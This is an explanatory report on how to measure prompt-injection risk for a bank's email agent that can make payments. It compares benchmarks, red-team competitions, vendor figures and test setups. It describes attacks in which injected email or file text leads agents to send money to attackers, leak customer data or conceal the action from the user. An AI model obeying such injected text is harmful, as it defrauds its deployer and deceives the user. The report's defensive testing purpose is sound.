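Before paying for a test, the bank can use the method to find out which controls block a harm. But a risk officer can't tell from the scores how often to expect the harm. A score of 3 may mean an unlikely disaster or a likely nuisance, and the fall from 6 to 3 doesn't mean that the risk halved. MATRA's levels aren't tied to percentages, so a filter that cut successful attacks from 40% to 15% might leave the score unchanged. The calculation also leaves out the number of emails, although the same low chance per email would lead to harm more often at a bank that reads 200,000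 a year than at one that reads far fewer. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihoods rest on expert judgement and suggest using red-team results to calibrate them.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Researchers differ on what counts as reaching it. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), an attack succeeds if the model reveals a planted secret, writes a particular marker or selects a forbidden action. A bank would care much more about some of these than others.

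*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much the definition matters. The researchers, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, used Tencent's own testing tool on DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for building agents. They ran the framework's real code with a DeepSeek model but replaced the tools with simulations. Six simulated tools returned content such as web pages and emails, and eight recorded attempts to send messages, run commands or transfer money without carrying them out. The attacker controlled only the content that the agent read.

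The test covered every combination of 16 types of content, two forms of delivery (plain text or a realistic file), 35 attacker goals and 13 ways of wording the attack, for a total of 14,560 runs. Of the 35 goals, 32 required a sensitive action, including four that required a money transfer. The remaining three required only that the agent output a chosen marker.

A program and a language model each scored every run. The program checked whether the agent had called the right tool with the right details, such as the attacker's account number, or had given a short answer consisting mostly of the marker. The language model read the full record and classified the attack as a full success, a partial success or a failure. The overall rate of full success was 5.6% according to the program and 5.3% according to the model. Including partial successes, the rates were 7.6% for the program and 12.6% for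 the model.

The overall figures combine two types of goal with very different success rates. According to the language-model judge, attacks fully succeeded in 35.7% of runs that needed only an output and in 2.5% of runs that needed a sensitive action. The three output goals made up less than 9% of the runs but produced more than half of the full successes. If the researchers had run equal numbers of each type and the two rates had held, the overall rate would have been about 19% with the same agent and attacks.

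The bank cares about actions, but it still can't simply adopt the 2.5% figure, which averages 32 goals and doesn't isolate money transfers. The study fixed the attack wordings in advance and ran each combination once, so an attacker who learned from failures might do better. The agent's replies alone can also harm the bank if they go straight to customers. Ying and colleagues say their percentages apply only to the configuration they tested.

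The assessment also gives the bank a reason to test attachments as real files. According to the program, instructions hidden in invisible characters never achieved full success in plain text but succeeded in 25.5% of runs when they arrived in a file.

### The attacker's access, knowledge and attempt budget

The bank's most obvious attacker is an outsider with an email address, who can send messages and read the replies but can't see the agent's instructions. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows somewhat more. He can read the public descriptions of the tools and use the agent's earlier responses to plan later attempts, but he can't see the model's internals or private instructions. This assumption is sensible for a bank that bought a widely sold product, because an attacker may be able to buy the same product and practise on it.

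The attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets in a test. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that most published success rates still come from fixed sets of attacks, and it gives the success rate for each scenario as a function of the budget. An attacker can send many emails at little expense, so a budget of one is hard to justify for the bank. A thousand attack emails would be only half a percent of its yearly mail. But a bank that blocks a sender after three suspicious messages could justify a smaller budget, provided it also tests whether the attacker can switch addresses.

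### The unit of the result

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when two attack success rates can be compared. Its examples are jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, but the statistics also apply to prompt injection. An attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on what counts as success, the range of attacker goals and the test conditions, including the number of tries. Two rates can be compared only if these match closely enough and each test measures its probability accurately.

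They discuss a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one against the same model. For each goal, the new method got credit for the most promising of 392 responses, whereas the older method had one. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is about 98%. The comparison therefore couldn't show that the new method was better.

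The bank could report its result per attempt, per task, per attacker or per year. The rate per attempt is the share of attack emails that work. The rate per task is the share of attacked tasks, such as refund requests, in which the attacker succeeds. The rate per attacker is the chance that one person succeeds within their budget. A yearly figure also requires an estimate of how many attackers will try, which testing the agent cannot provide.

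### A one-page specification for the bank

The table fills in the missing facts with illustrative assumptions.

| Item | The bank's entry |
| --- | --- |
| System under test | A copy of the live agent on a stated date, with the versions of the model, instructions, harness, attachment reader, filters and tools. Payments go to a test ledger. |
| Control | Developer: model and harness. Tool supplier: attachment reader. Bank: instructions, permissions, data and payment limits. |
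| Paths for outside text | Email subject, body and headers; attachments as real files; earlier messages; payment references. No memory between cases. Tool descriptions need a separate supplier test. |
| Tools and limits | Look up any customer's account, read-only. Pay up to $5,000 to any account, with no limit on the number of payments. Reply to the sender without review. |
| Harms, worst first | 1. Payment to an account the attacker chose. 2. Another customer's data in a reply. 3. A false statement to a customer in the bank's name. |
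| Success rule | 1. The test ledger accepts the payment. 2. The reply contains at least one field from another customer's record. 3. The reply contains the statement the attacker wanted. Blocked attempts count separately. |
| Attacker's access | Several email addresses and one genuine customer account. |
| Attacker's knowledge | Sees replies and public product documents, but not the bank's instructions or filters. |
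| Attempt budget | 100 emails per goal, with changes after each reply. |
| Result | For each harm, the share of goals reached within 1, 10 and 100 emails, with the number of goals tested. |

Some entries are judgement calls. Another bank might rank a data leak above a payment, because a leak has no equivalent of the $5,000 limit on each payment.

### How two competent teams could disagree

Suppose one team follows this specification for harmful payments. A second team tests the same agent for the same harm but sends one email per goal, to cover as many goals as possible. It finds that 1% of its emails work.

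If every goal has the same 1% chance of success on each try, the first team will find that the attacker achieves 63% of goals within 100 emails, even without learning from the replies. If one goal in a hundred works every time and the rest never do, the first team will find that the attacker achieves only 1%. The second team would report 1% in both cases, so the risk officer can't convert its result into the share of goals achieved within 100 emails without repeated tries at each goal.

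The teams could also define a successful attack differently. If the second team counted any reply containing a marker as a success, its rate might rise sharply, as it did for DeepSeek Harness. This could offset the effect of the smaller budget, and both teams might then report 20% while measuring different things, without either having made a mistake.

No standards body has settled which specification a bank should use. NIST plans separate guidance for single agents and groups of agents in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, a project to adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI. As of 20 October 2026, the project's only public drafts were a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI.

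## What developers' and vendors' published figures show

The bank now has a one-page specification but no results to put in it. Before it pays for a test, it can collect published figures from public benchmarks, hacking competitions, sellers' claims about filters, and system cards, in which developers report tests of a model at release. Most of these figures describe a model rather than the agent the bank is buying.

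Figures for finished agent products are harder to find. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first public database of agents in use, found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety and risk management. The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents and includes evaluation and safety among its six categories, so a buyer can use it to check what a developer has disclosed. If the developer has published no security tests for a product, the buyer has to rely on figures for the model inside it.

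### How AgentDojo produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers still use AgentDojo, the benchmark Sakib and colleagues used to compare attack paths. *AgentDojo* (2024) launched with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current total at more than 900 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal.

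Each case runs in a simulated workplace, such as a bank account with a transaction history and a folder of files. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill in the folder. Before the run starts, the benchmark inserts the attack text where an outsider's words could naturally appear, in this case inside the bill. The agent reads the bill and calls its tools, which change the simulated account. At the end, ordinary software checks the account to see whether money went to the attacker. This avoids the errors a language model could make in judging the outcome.

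AgentDojo also checks whether the agent can carry out each attacker's goal when that goal is presented as an ordinary user request. A model that fails this check would look secure in the attack test only because it can't do the task.

AgentDojo's attacks are a static test set, written before anyone knew which system they would test. AgentDojo describes them as relatively simple, and developers have had two years to train against similar ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) reports that after researchers trained two small models to resist prompt injection, off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text succeeded much more often on a harder set of cases.

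Other tests have become outdated in the same way. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them, scoring too close to perfect for the results to be informative, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic replaced an older benchmark for a similar reason, TechFeed reports. AgentDojo can still reveal large differences in some cases, as Sakib and colleagues showed by moving the attack from a tool's output to its description.

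*StepGuard* (2026) describes a successor, AgentDyn, with longer tasks that require the agent to revise its plan and outside text that sometimes contains helpful instructions. This addresses a gap that matters to the bank. An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would resist most injections, but it would be useless to the bank, whose customers write in to ask for things. The email agent has to act on a genuine refund request and refuse a malicious one that may look much like it.

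### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, asked the public to write new attacks in a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The competition's sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute and several large developers. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, advised on the scenarios and scoring. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

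Each scenario gave the attacker control of one piece of outside text, such as a marketing email in a user's inbox. The attacker could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action to make the agent take. After each attempt, the attacker saw the agent's response and could try again, or ask for a verdict if the attack seemed to have worked. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final reply concealed it from the user.

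The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's two smaller models, and 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Opus 4.5 looks less secure when counting scenarios instead of attempts, since participants found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They found at least one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

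Rates also varied by type of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that call tools, 3.13% against agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% against coding agents. The bank's agent belongs to the first group. But the order wasn't the same for every model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it called tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding scores were lower partly because they built those scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training.

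The competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it, which is a stricter definition than the bank would use. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. If the bank's agent pays a thief, the bank loses the money even if the agent discloses the payment, although disclosure might help the bank to recall it. By the same calculation, Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

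The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 of their attempts. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those submitted for a verdict. The higher figure is closer to how often an attack succeeds once the attacker expects it to work, because the lower one includes a great deal of trial and error.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation and the target. They also asked vendors to switch off their filters. But the average attempt came from someone still experimenting, and a good attack can succeed far more often. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5, about five times each model's competition rate.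 The researchers warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployments.

The competition has become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty that pays people for finding flaws in agents as developers ship them. Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). The bank would learn more from attacks on shipped products than from attacks on bare models, but it would still learn nothing about its own instructions and permissions.

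### Two system cards and one benchmark

Gray Swan also turns successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that developers can run on new models. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and OpenAI used it on GPT-6 Astra in September. Both developers report the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts works. It is 2.0% for Opus 5, as quoted from the card in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and 8.5% for Astra.

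Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards report different rates for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the model's name, the benchmark's name and the attempt budget all match. The rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, whereas OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition in early 2026. OpenAI also notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them. Differences like these could also affect the comparison between Opus 5 and Astra, from which a buyer might conclude that Opus 5 is four times as resistant.

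Comparing models within one card is safer than comparing them across cards. In Anthropic's card, the attack success rate for Opus 5 was a tenth of Sol's, and the rate for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, was 16.5%. In OpenAI's card, Astra's rate was a little under a third of Sol's. If Sol's results are a fair way to link the two tests, Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better than Astra does. This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison because a harder set of attacks may not raise every model's rate in proportion.

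Astra looks better on OpenAI's own test, which uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red and reports the share of attacks that fail. Astra scored 99.79% against indirect injection, up from 96.23% for Sol. The attacker's success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of 18, compared with a factor of about three on Gray Swan's benchmark. The tests allow different numbers of attempts, so the two factors aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, and a model should improve most on attacks that resemble those in its training.

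The versions of GPT-5.6 rank differently on the same two tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks in OpenAI's indirect tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol, the least resistant of the three on that test, is the most resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to Anthropic's card.

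A third kind of test covers agents that operate a web browser. In Anthropic's figures for these agents, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, VentureBeat reports. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the same model's rate for a single attempt was 0.5%. A buyer who saw only one of these figures could conclude that Opus 4.8 is either badly exposed or nearly immune. For Opus 5, the browser figure fell to zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

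The available figures for Google's newest models come from Gray Swan, which opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's models ranked close behind. The tracker uses version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so Argon's 2.3% can't be compared with the 2.0% that Anthropic published for Opus 5 in July.

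| Model | Attacks and setting | Attempt budget | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's card | 1,130 Gray Swan attacks; coding, tools, screen | 1 and 15 | 0.2% and 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Anthropic's card | The same | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's card | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks; coding, tools, screen | 15 | 8.5%, safeguards on |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's card | The same | 15 | 27.0% |
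| GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's card | OpenAI's automated attacker; indirect injection | Average per query | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's card | 129 browser environments | 1 | 31.5% with safeguards off, 0.5% with them on |
| Gemini 4 Argon, in Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan benchmark, version 2.0 | 15 | 2.3% |

### Why the choice of attacks sets the score

The mix of attacks in a benchmark can change a model's score more than a year of safety training does. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks from one model on another, none of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. A benchmark filled with attacks that worked on weak models will therefore make any strong model look excellent, and most of the attacks in their benchmark had succeeded against less resistant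 models.

Replaying old attacks on a new model also leaves out attackers who would study that model and write different attacks. The 2.0% figure for Opus 5 is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds when every attempt uses an attack that had already worked on an earlier model.

Developers may have an advantage too. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks made on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sharing these attacks is a good way to improve security, but if a developer trains on them and then reports a score on a benchmark drawn from the same competition, the score will partly reflect practice. Neither card shows that this happened. Gray Swan keeps the tracker's test items private to reduce the problem.

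Gray Swan isn't entirely neutral. Developers sponsor its competitions, Anthropic proposed the first one, and Gray Swan built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, with an attack success rate of 94.3% within 15 attacks, which is some evidence that the collaboration hasn't skewed results in Nvidia's favour.

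### What filter sellers' figures leave out

To judge an injection filter, a bank needs its detection rate (the share of attacks it catches), its false-alarm rate (the share of legitimate messages it blocks) and a description of the messages used to measure both. A seller who advertises only a detection rate leaves out the false alarms, which matter because a filter that blocked every message would detect every attack.

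Suppose 200 of the bank's 200,000 emails are attacks, and the bank buys a filter that detects 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate emails. The filter catches 198 attacks and misses two. It also blocks 1,998 legitimate emails, so about ten of every eleven blocked messages come from honest customers. The bank must either pay someone to read the blocked messages or leave those customers without an answer. The 99% detection rate holds only if the bank's attackers write like the attackers in the seller's test.

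Even when a filter correctly flags an attack, blocking the document can keep the agent from finishing its task, because the document may also contain information the agent needs. Help Net Security describes a test of PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards any email or document it flags. Under one type of attack, PromptGuard stopped slightly more injections than a specially trained model did, but the agent using it completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time. A seller could truthfully report the first result and omit the second. *StepGuard* measures both attack success and task completion with its own guard model placed in front of an agent's tools, and a buyer should request both figures.

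The benefit of safeguards varies widely across the tests in Anthropic's system cards. In the browser test, safeguards removed nearly all successful attacks on Opus 4.8. In a test of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that attackers allowed up to 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of about a quarter. The models, attempt budgets and possibly the safeguards differ between the two tests, so comparing the results doesn't isolate the safeguards' effect.

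Microsoft sells a filter called Prompt Shields and combines it with other measures, such as marking outside text as untrusted. It has also developed FIDES, which tracks where information came from and deterministically blocks certain information flows, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A detection rate makes sense for Prompt Shields, but for a system like FIDES the bank should ask which flows it blocks and whether it covers the payment tool.

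Sellers also often state how many attacks they have tested against. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH studied whether a larger number means a better test. They ran two automated attack tools on the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that neither had seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons, although 40 tasks is a small sample and the team had picked tasks already known to be vulnerable.

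The likely reason is repetition. An attack tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it with new wording, so thousands of attacks may use only a few techniques. People also do this. One participant in the Gray Swan competition submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The bank should ask a seller how many different techniques its test included.

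Companies that sell testing have the opposite incentive, because alarming results bring them customers. PromptArmor, a security vendor, describes its benchmark *FrontierBreach* as the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker also records successful attacks on that model. PromptArmor's test uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, which are closer to a bank's work than the tasks in most benchmarks.

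### Why a model's figure doesn't carry over

The bank's agent will have its own instructions, tools, filters and sources of text, and each can change the result. The Anthropic system card that gives 78.6% for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface also reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Neither figure predicts how the model would handle the bank's inbox.

On LivePI, another benchmark, average scores hide a weak point. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists overall attack success rates in May 2026 from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But when the attacks came through group chat messages, they succeeded every time against all five models listed, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but a company whose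 agent read group chats would gain little from choosing the model with the best average.

Settings that look unrelated to security can also affect how often attacks succeed. One is thinking, a mode in which many models can write out their reasoning before they act. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's browser rate was 0.5% with thinking and zero without it. For Kimi K2, the replayed competition attacks worked less often with thinking (30%) than without it (35%). A deployer who turns thinking on or off to save money or improve answers may no longer be running the configuration that the developer tested.

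As TechRepublic notes, OpenAI's figures measure successful attempts in its own test environments. They do not measure the probability of a breach in actual use, which also depends on how often attackers try.

Published figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by mid-November Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. If the bank's supplier moves to the new model, the September figures will describe a model the bank no longer uses.

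### Ranking models and ruling out weak ones

Published figures are more useful for choosing a model than for estimating risk. When a test gives every model the same attacks and the same budget, many of the flaws described above affect all the models alike. For example, giving the attacker unrealistic knowledge will raise every model's attack success rate, but the models' ranking may still be informative.

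The competition gives some support for this. Gray Swan gave the models random names, so participants didn't know which one they were attacking, and most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers. The ranking stayed broadly the same when the researchers replayed the collected attacks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, last by a wide margin in the competition, was no longer the worst. They also found no reliable link between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and its resistance to injection (the correlation was −0.31, with a *p*-value of 0.3). A buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest, so a ranking of injection resistance adds information to a general ranking.

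The ranking of models isn't always stable, however. Many pairs of models swapped places in Sakib and colleagues' tests when the attack took a different path, and the three versions of GPT-5.6 ranked in a different order in OpenAI's test than in Gray Swan's. Small differences therefore aren't a sound basis for ranking models, and even a large one may apply to only one attack path.

Published figures can justify excluding a model much more easily than they can justify trusting one. If a few ready-made attacks succeed against a model, a bank has direct evidence that an attacker could do the same, and only a filter or a limit outside the model is likely to prevent it. If those attacks fail, better ones might still work.

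In the December tracker results, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Kimi figure comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Both are open-weight models, and Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that a company hosting such a model itself would want to know that it behaves reasonably by default. The bank could still run one behind strict controls, for instance in an agent that can't send anything or make payments. But it should rule out both for an agent that reads strangers' emails and starts payments, unless a supplier can show test results for a complete system.

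That leaves models such as Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.3% and 2.5%. The bank can't choose between them on a difference of 0.2 points. It also can't copy either number into the result row of its specification, because nobody has yet attacked those models through the bank's inbox while they had access to its payment tool.

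## Testing the deployed agent

The bank has to attack its own agent to fill in that row, and there is no agreed procedure for this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI institutes, ran a joint exercise to work towards common practices for testing agents. One of the exercise's two strands covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the bank's main worries.

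Researchers who test agents follow broadly the same steps. They build a safe copy of the agent, put attack text where an outsider could put it, and give the agent ordinary work. They record what it does and decide whether the attack succeeded.

### A copy that cannot pay anyone

The test copy needs the same model version, instructions, filters, attachment reader and permissions as the live agent. Only the systems its tools connect to are different. The payment tool takes the same details and returns the same confirmation, but writes to a test ledger. The account lookup reads invented customers' records, and replies go to a mailbox the testers own. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, describes a similar setup for testing whether an agent would download and run a hostile program. CAISI staff gave the agent a command line inside an isolated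 container that stood in for the user's computer.

A stand-in that behaves differently from the real tool can make the test result wrong. Suppose the test payment tool rejects every account number it doesn't recognise. An agent that has fallen for an attack will try to pay the thief and fail, and the testers will record the attack as unsuccessful. Established benchmarks have faults too. CAISI staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, partly by fixing bugs in its attack scenarios. The bank can catch many such faults by using AgentDojo's check, in which testers give the copy each harmful payment as a plain instruction and see whether it reaches the ledger.

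Testers should reset the copy between runs and log every tool call, along with the text the agent had read by that point and what the surrounding software did with the call. Without the log, they can't tell whether the model ignored an attack, a filter removed it, or the model tried to pay and the payment system refused. In the last case, only the payment system stopped the attack, and the bank would want to know that before anyone relaxes a payment limit.

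### Attacks inside ordinary work

An injection reaches the email agent while it is doing something else, so the test has to include that something else. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, describe a way to turn any collection of ordinary agent tasks into an injection test:

1. The agent does a task with no attack present, and the software records everything it reads and does.
2. A language model works out which of the things the agent read were necessary for the task and who wrote each one. It then picks a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker.
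3. A second model writes the attack text and revises it over up to 12 rounds.
4. The software inserts the final text in the original environment and runs the agent again.

The bank could start from last month's correspondence, with names and account numbers replaced.

In the second step, the bank will need to distinguish bystanders, such as a stranger whose unrelated email is in the same inbox, from people with a legitimate part in the task, who may influence its outcome. Wang and colleagues count an attack by someone with a part in the task only if it obtains something that person has no right to decide. A company that sends a bill decides the amount on it, so an inflated bill is not an injection. Nor is a customer's false claim that the bank charged her twice, which the bank's usual checks on refund claims should deal with. If her email contains a fake approval from a manager, however,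 it is an injection. The false claim and the fake approval could both cost the bank money, but a test that mixed them would count ordinary fraud as a failure of the agent.

Tests should also vary the attacker's goals. An attack can divert an action the agent was already going to take, for instance by changing who receives a refund, or it can add a new action. In a simulated set of consumer apps, Wang and colleagues found that diversions succeeded more often. A test that only tried to trigger extra payments could therefore miss the attacks more likely to succeed.

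The user's instructions to the agent also affect the result. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted the user requests in AgentDojo by how much they left to outside text. Some requests stated the action and every detail, others named the action but left the amount or the recipient to a document, and the loosest told the agent to do whatever a document asked. AgentDojo's standard attack on an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the loosest requests, and in 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups.

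"Read this email and deal with it" is among the loosest requests, and it is roughly what the bank tells its agent 200,000 times a year. A benchmark average that includes many precise requests will probably make the agent look safer than it is. The difference persisted when the attacker adapted to PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. Attacks then succeeded in 54.2% of cases with the loosest requests and 17.3% with fully specified ones. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because, if the agent is already looking to outside text for its next action, the attack can pass as ordinary data and doesn't have to look like an instruction.

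### With safeguards on and off

The bank should run the same tasks four times, with and without attacks, and with the safeguards on and off in each case. The bank never intends to operate without safeguards, but it needs those runs to see whether the safeguards have any effect. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. The attack's success rate would have been close to zero with any filter placed in front of that model, even one that did nothing.

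The runs without attacks measure how much the safeguards impair the agent's normal work. Wang and colleagues measured both this impairment and the protection against attacks for eight published defences. The table gives some of their results for the consumer apps, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent's model and an attacker that adapted to each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Task score with no attack | Tokens used |
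| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 50.0% | 82.5% | 1.0× |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text came from outside | 25.0% | 80.4% | 1.09× |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a dummy task | 41.7% | 77.1% | 1.04× |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 35.4% | 65.1% | 1.67× |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to those the user's request implies | 22.9% | 70.5% | 1.82× |
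| CaMeL | Tracks where data came from and blocks unsafe uses of it | 0.0% | 33.7% | 2.31× |

A buyer who looked only at attack success rates would choose CaMeL, but that agent did well under half as much of its work and cost more than twice as much to run. Spotlighting halved the attack success rate at almost no extra cost, but a quarter of attacks still worked.

False alarms cause part of the lost work. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, reduced completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text the agent needed. The bank should count false alarms on its own past mail, including plenty of genuine messages that contain instructions, such as requests to send a refund to a new account.

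### Three sources of attacks

The bank can take its attacks from a static test set, generate them with an automated attacker that adapts to the agent, or pay people to write them.

The static set is by far the easiest to use. *AgentDojo* now comes in a free software package that a tester can install and start running with three commands. But the best models have saturated the static benchmarks since autumn 2025, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026).

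An automated adaptive attacker is usually another language model that writes an attack, sees what happens and tries again. The one in *AutoDojo* needs very little. It doesn't know which defence it faces, it learns only whether each attempt worked, and it gets six rounds. Its score for an attack text *x* is a simple count of successes:

$$S(x) = \sum_{r \in R} h(x, r)$$

Here *R* is a set of user requests that all lead the agent to read the same text, and *h* is 1 if the agent does what the attacker wants while handling request *r*, and 0 if it doesn't. Scoring across the whole set favours attacks that work reliably over those that succeed once by chance. It also fits the case where the attacker can't know what the agent will be doing when it reads his message.

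People are the most expensive source of attacks. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Ma and colleagues object that attacks produced with human help are hard to reproduce or scale up, which is a drawback for a bank that must retest whenever its supplier changes the model.

| | Static test set | Automated adaptive attacker | Human red team |
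| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Computing time | Computing time for the agent and the attacking model, plus the work of connecting them | Fees or prizes for every round |
| Skill | Low for ready-made tasks; higher to fit it to the bank's own tools | Engineers who can build the loop and tell whether the attacker is any good | Experienced attackers |
| Coverage | Known tricks, mostly in someone else's tasks | Many variations on each path the engineers connect | Fewer cases, but new ideas |
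| Repeatability | The same attacks every time | The same procedure, with different attacks each time | Low; depends on who takes part |
| Use for the bank | A quick check after every change | The main measurement | Before launch and after major changes |

### The attacker decides the answer

CAISI's January 2025 study clearly shows the effect of new attacks because the agent stayed the same and only the attacks changed. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on a random sample of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's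 other three settings, including a bank, even though the institutes hadn't designed them for those settings.

Holding back some of the tasks rules out that the testers had only found wording that suited a few cases. The bank should also hold back some of its own correspondence when it tests.

In CAISI's tests, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, all of them would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so some goals must have been much harder to reach than others. The bank therefore needs a separate result for each harm, as its specification requires.

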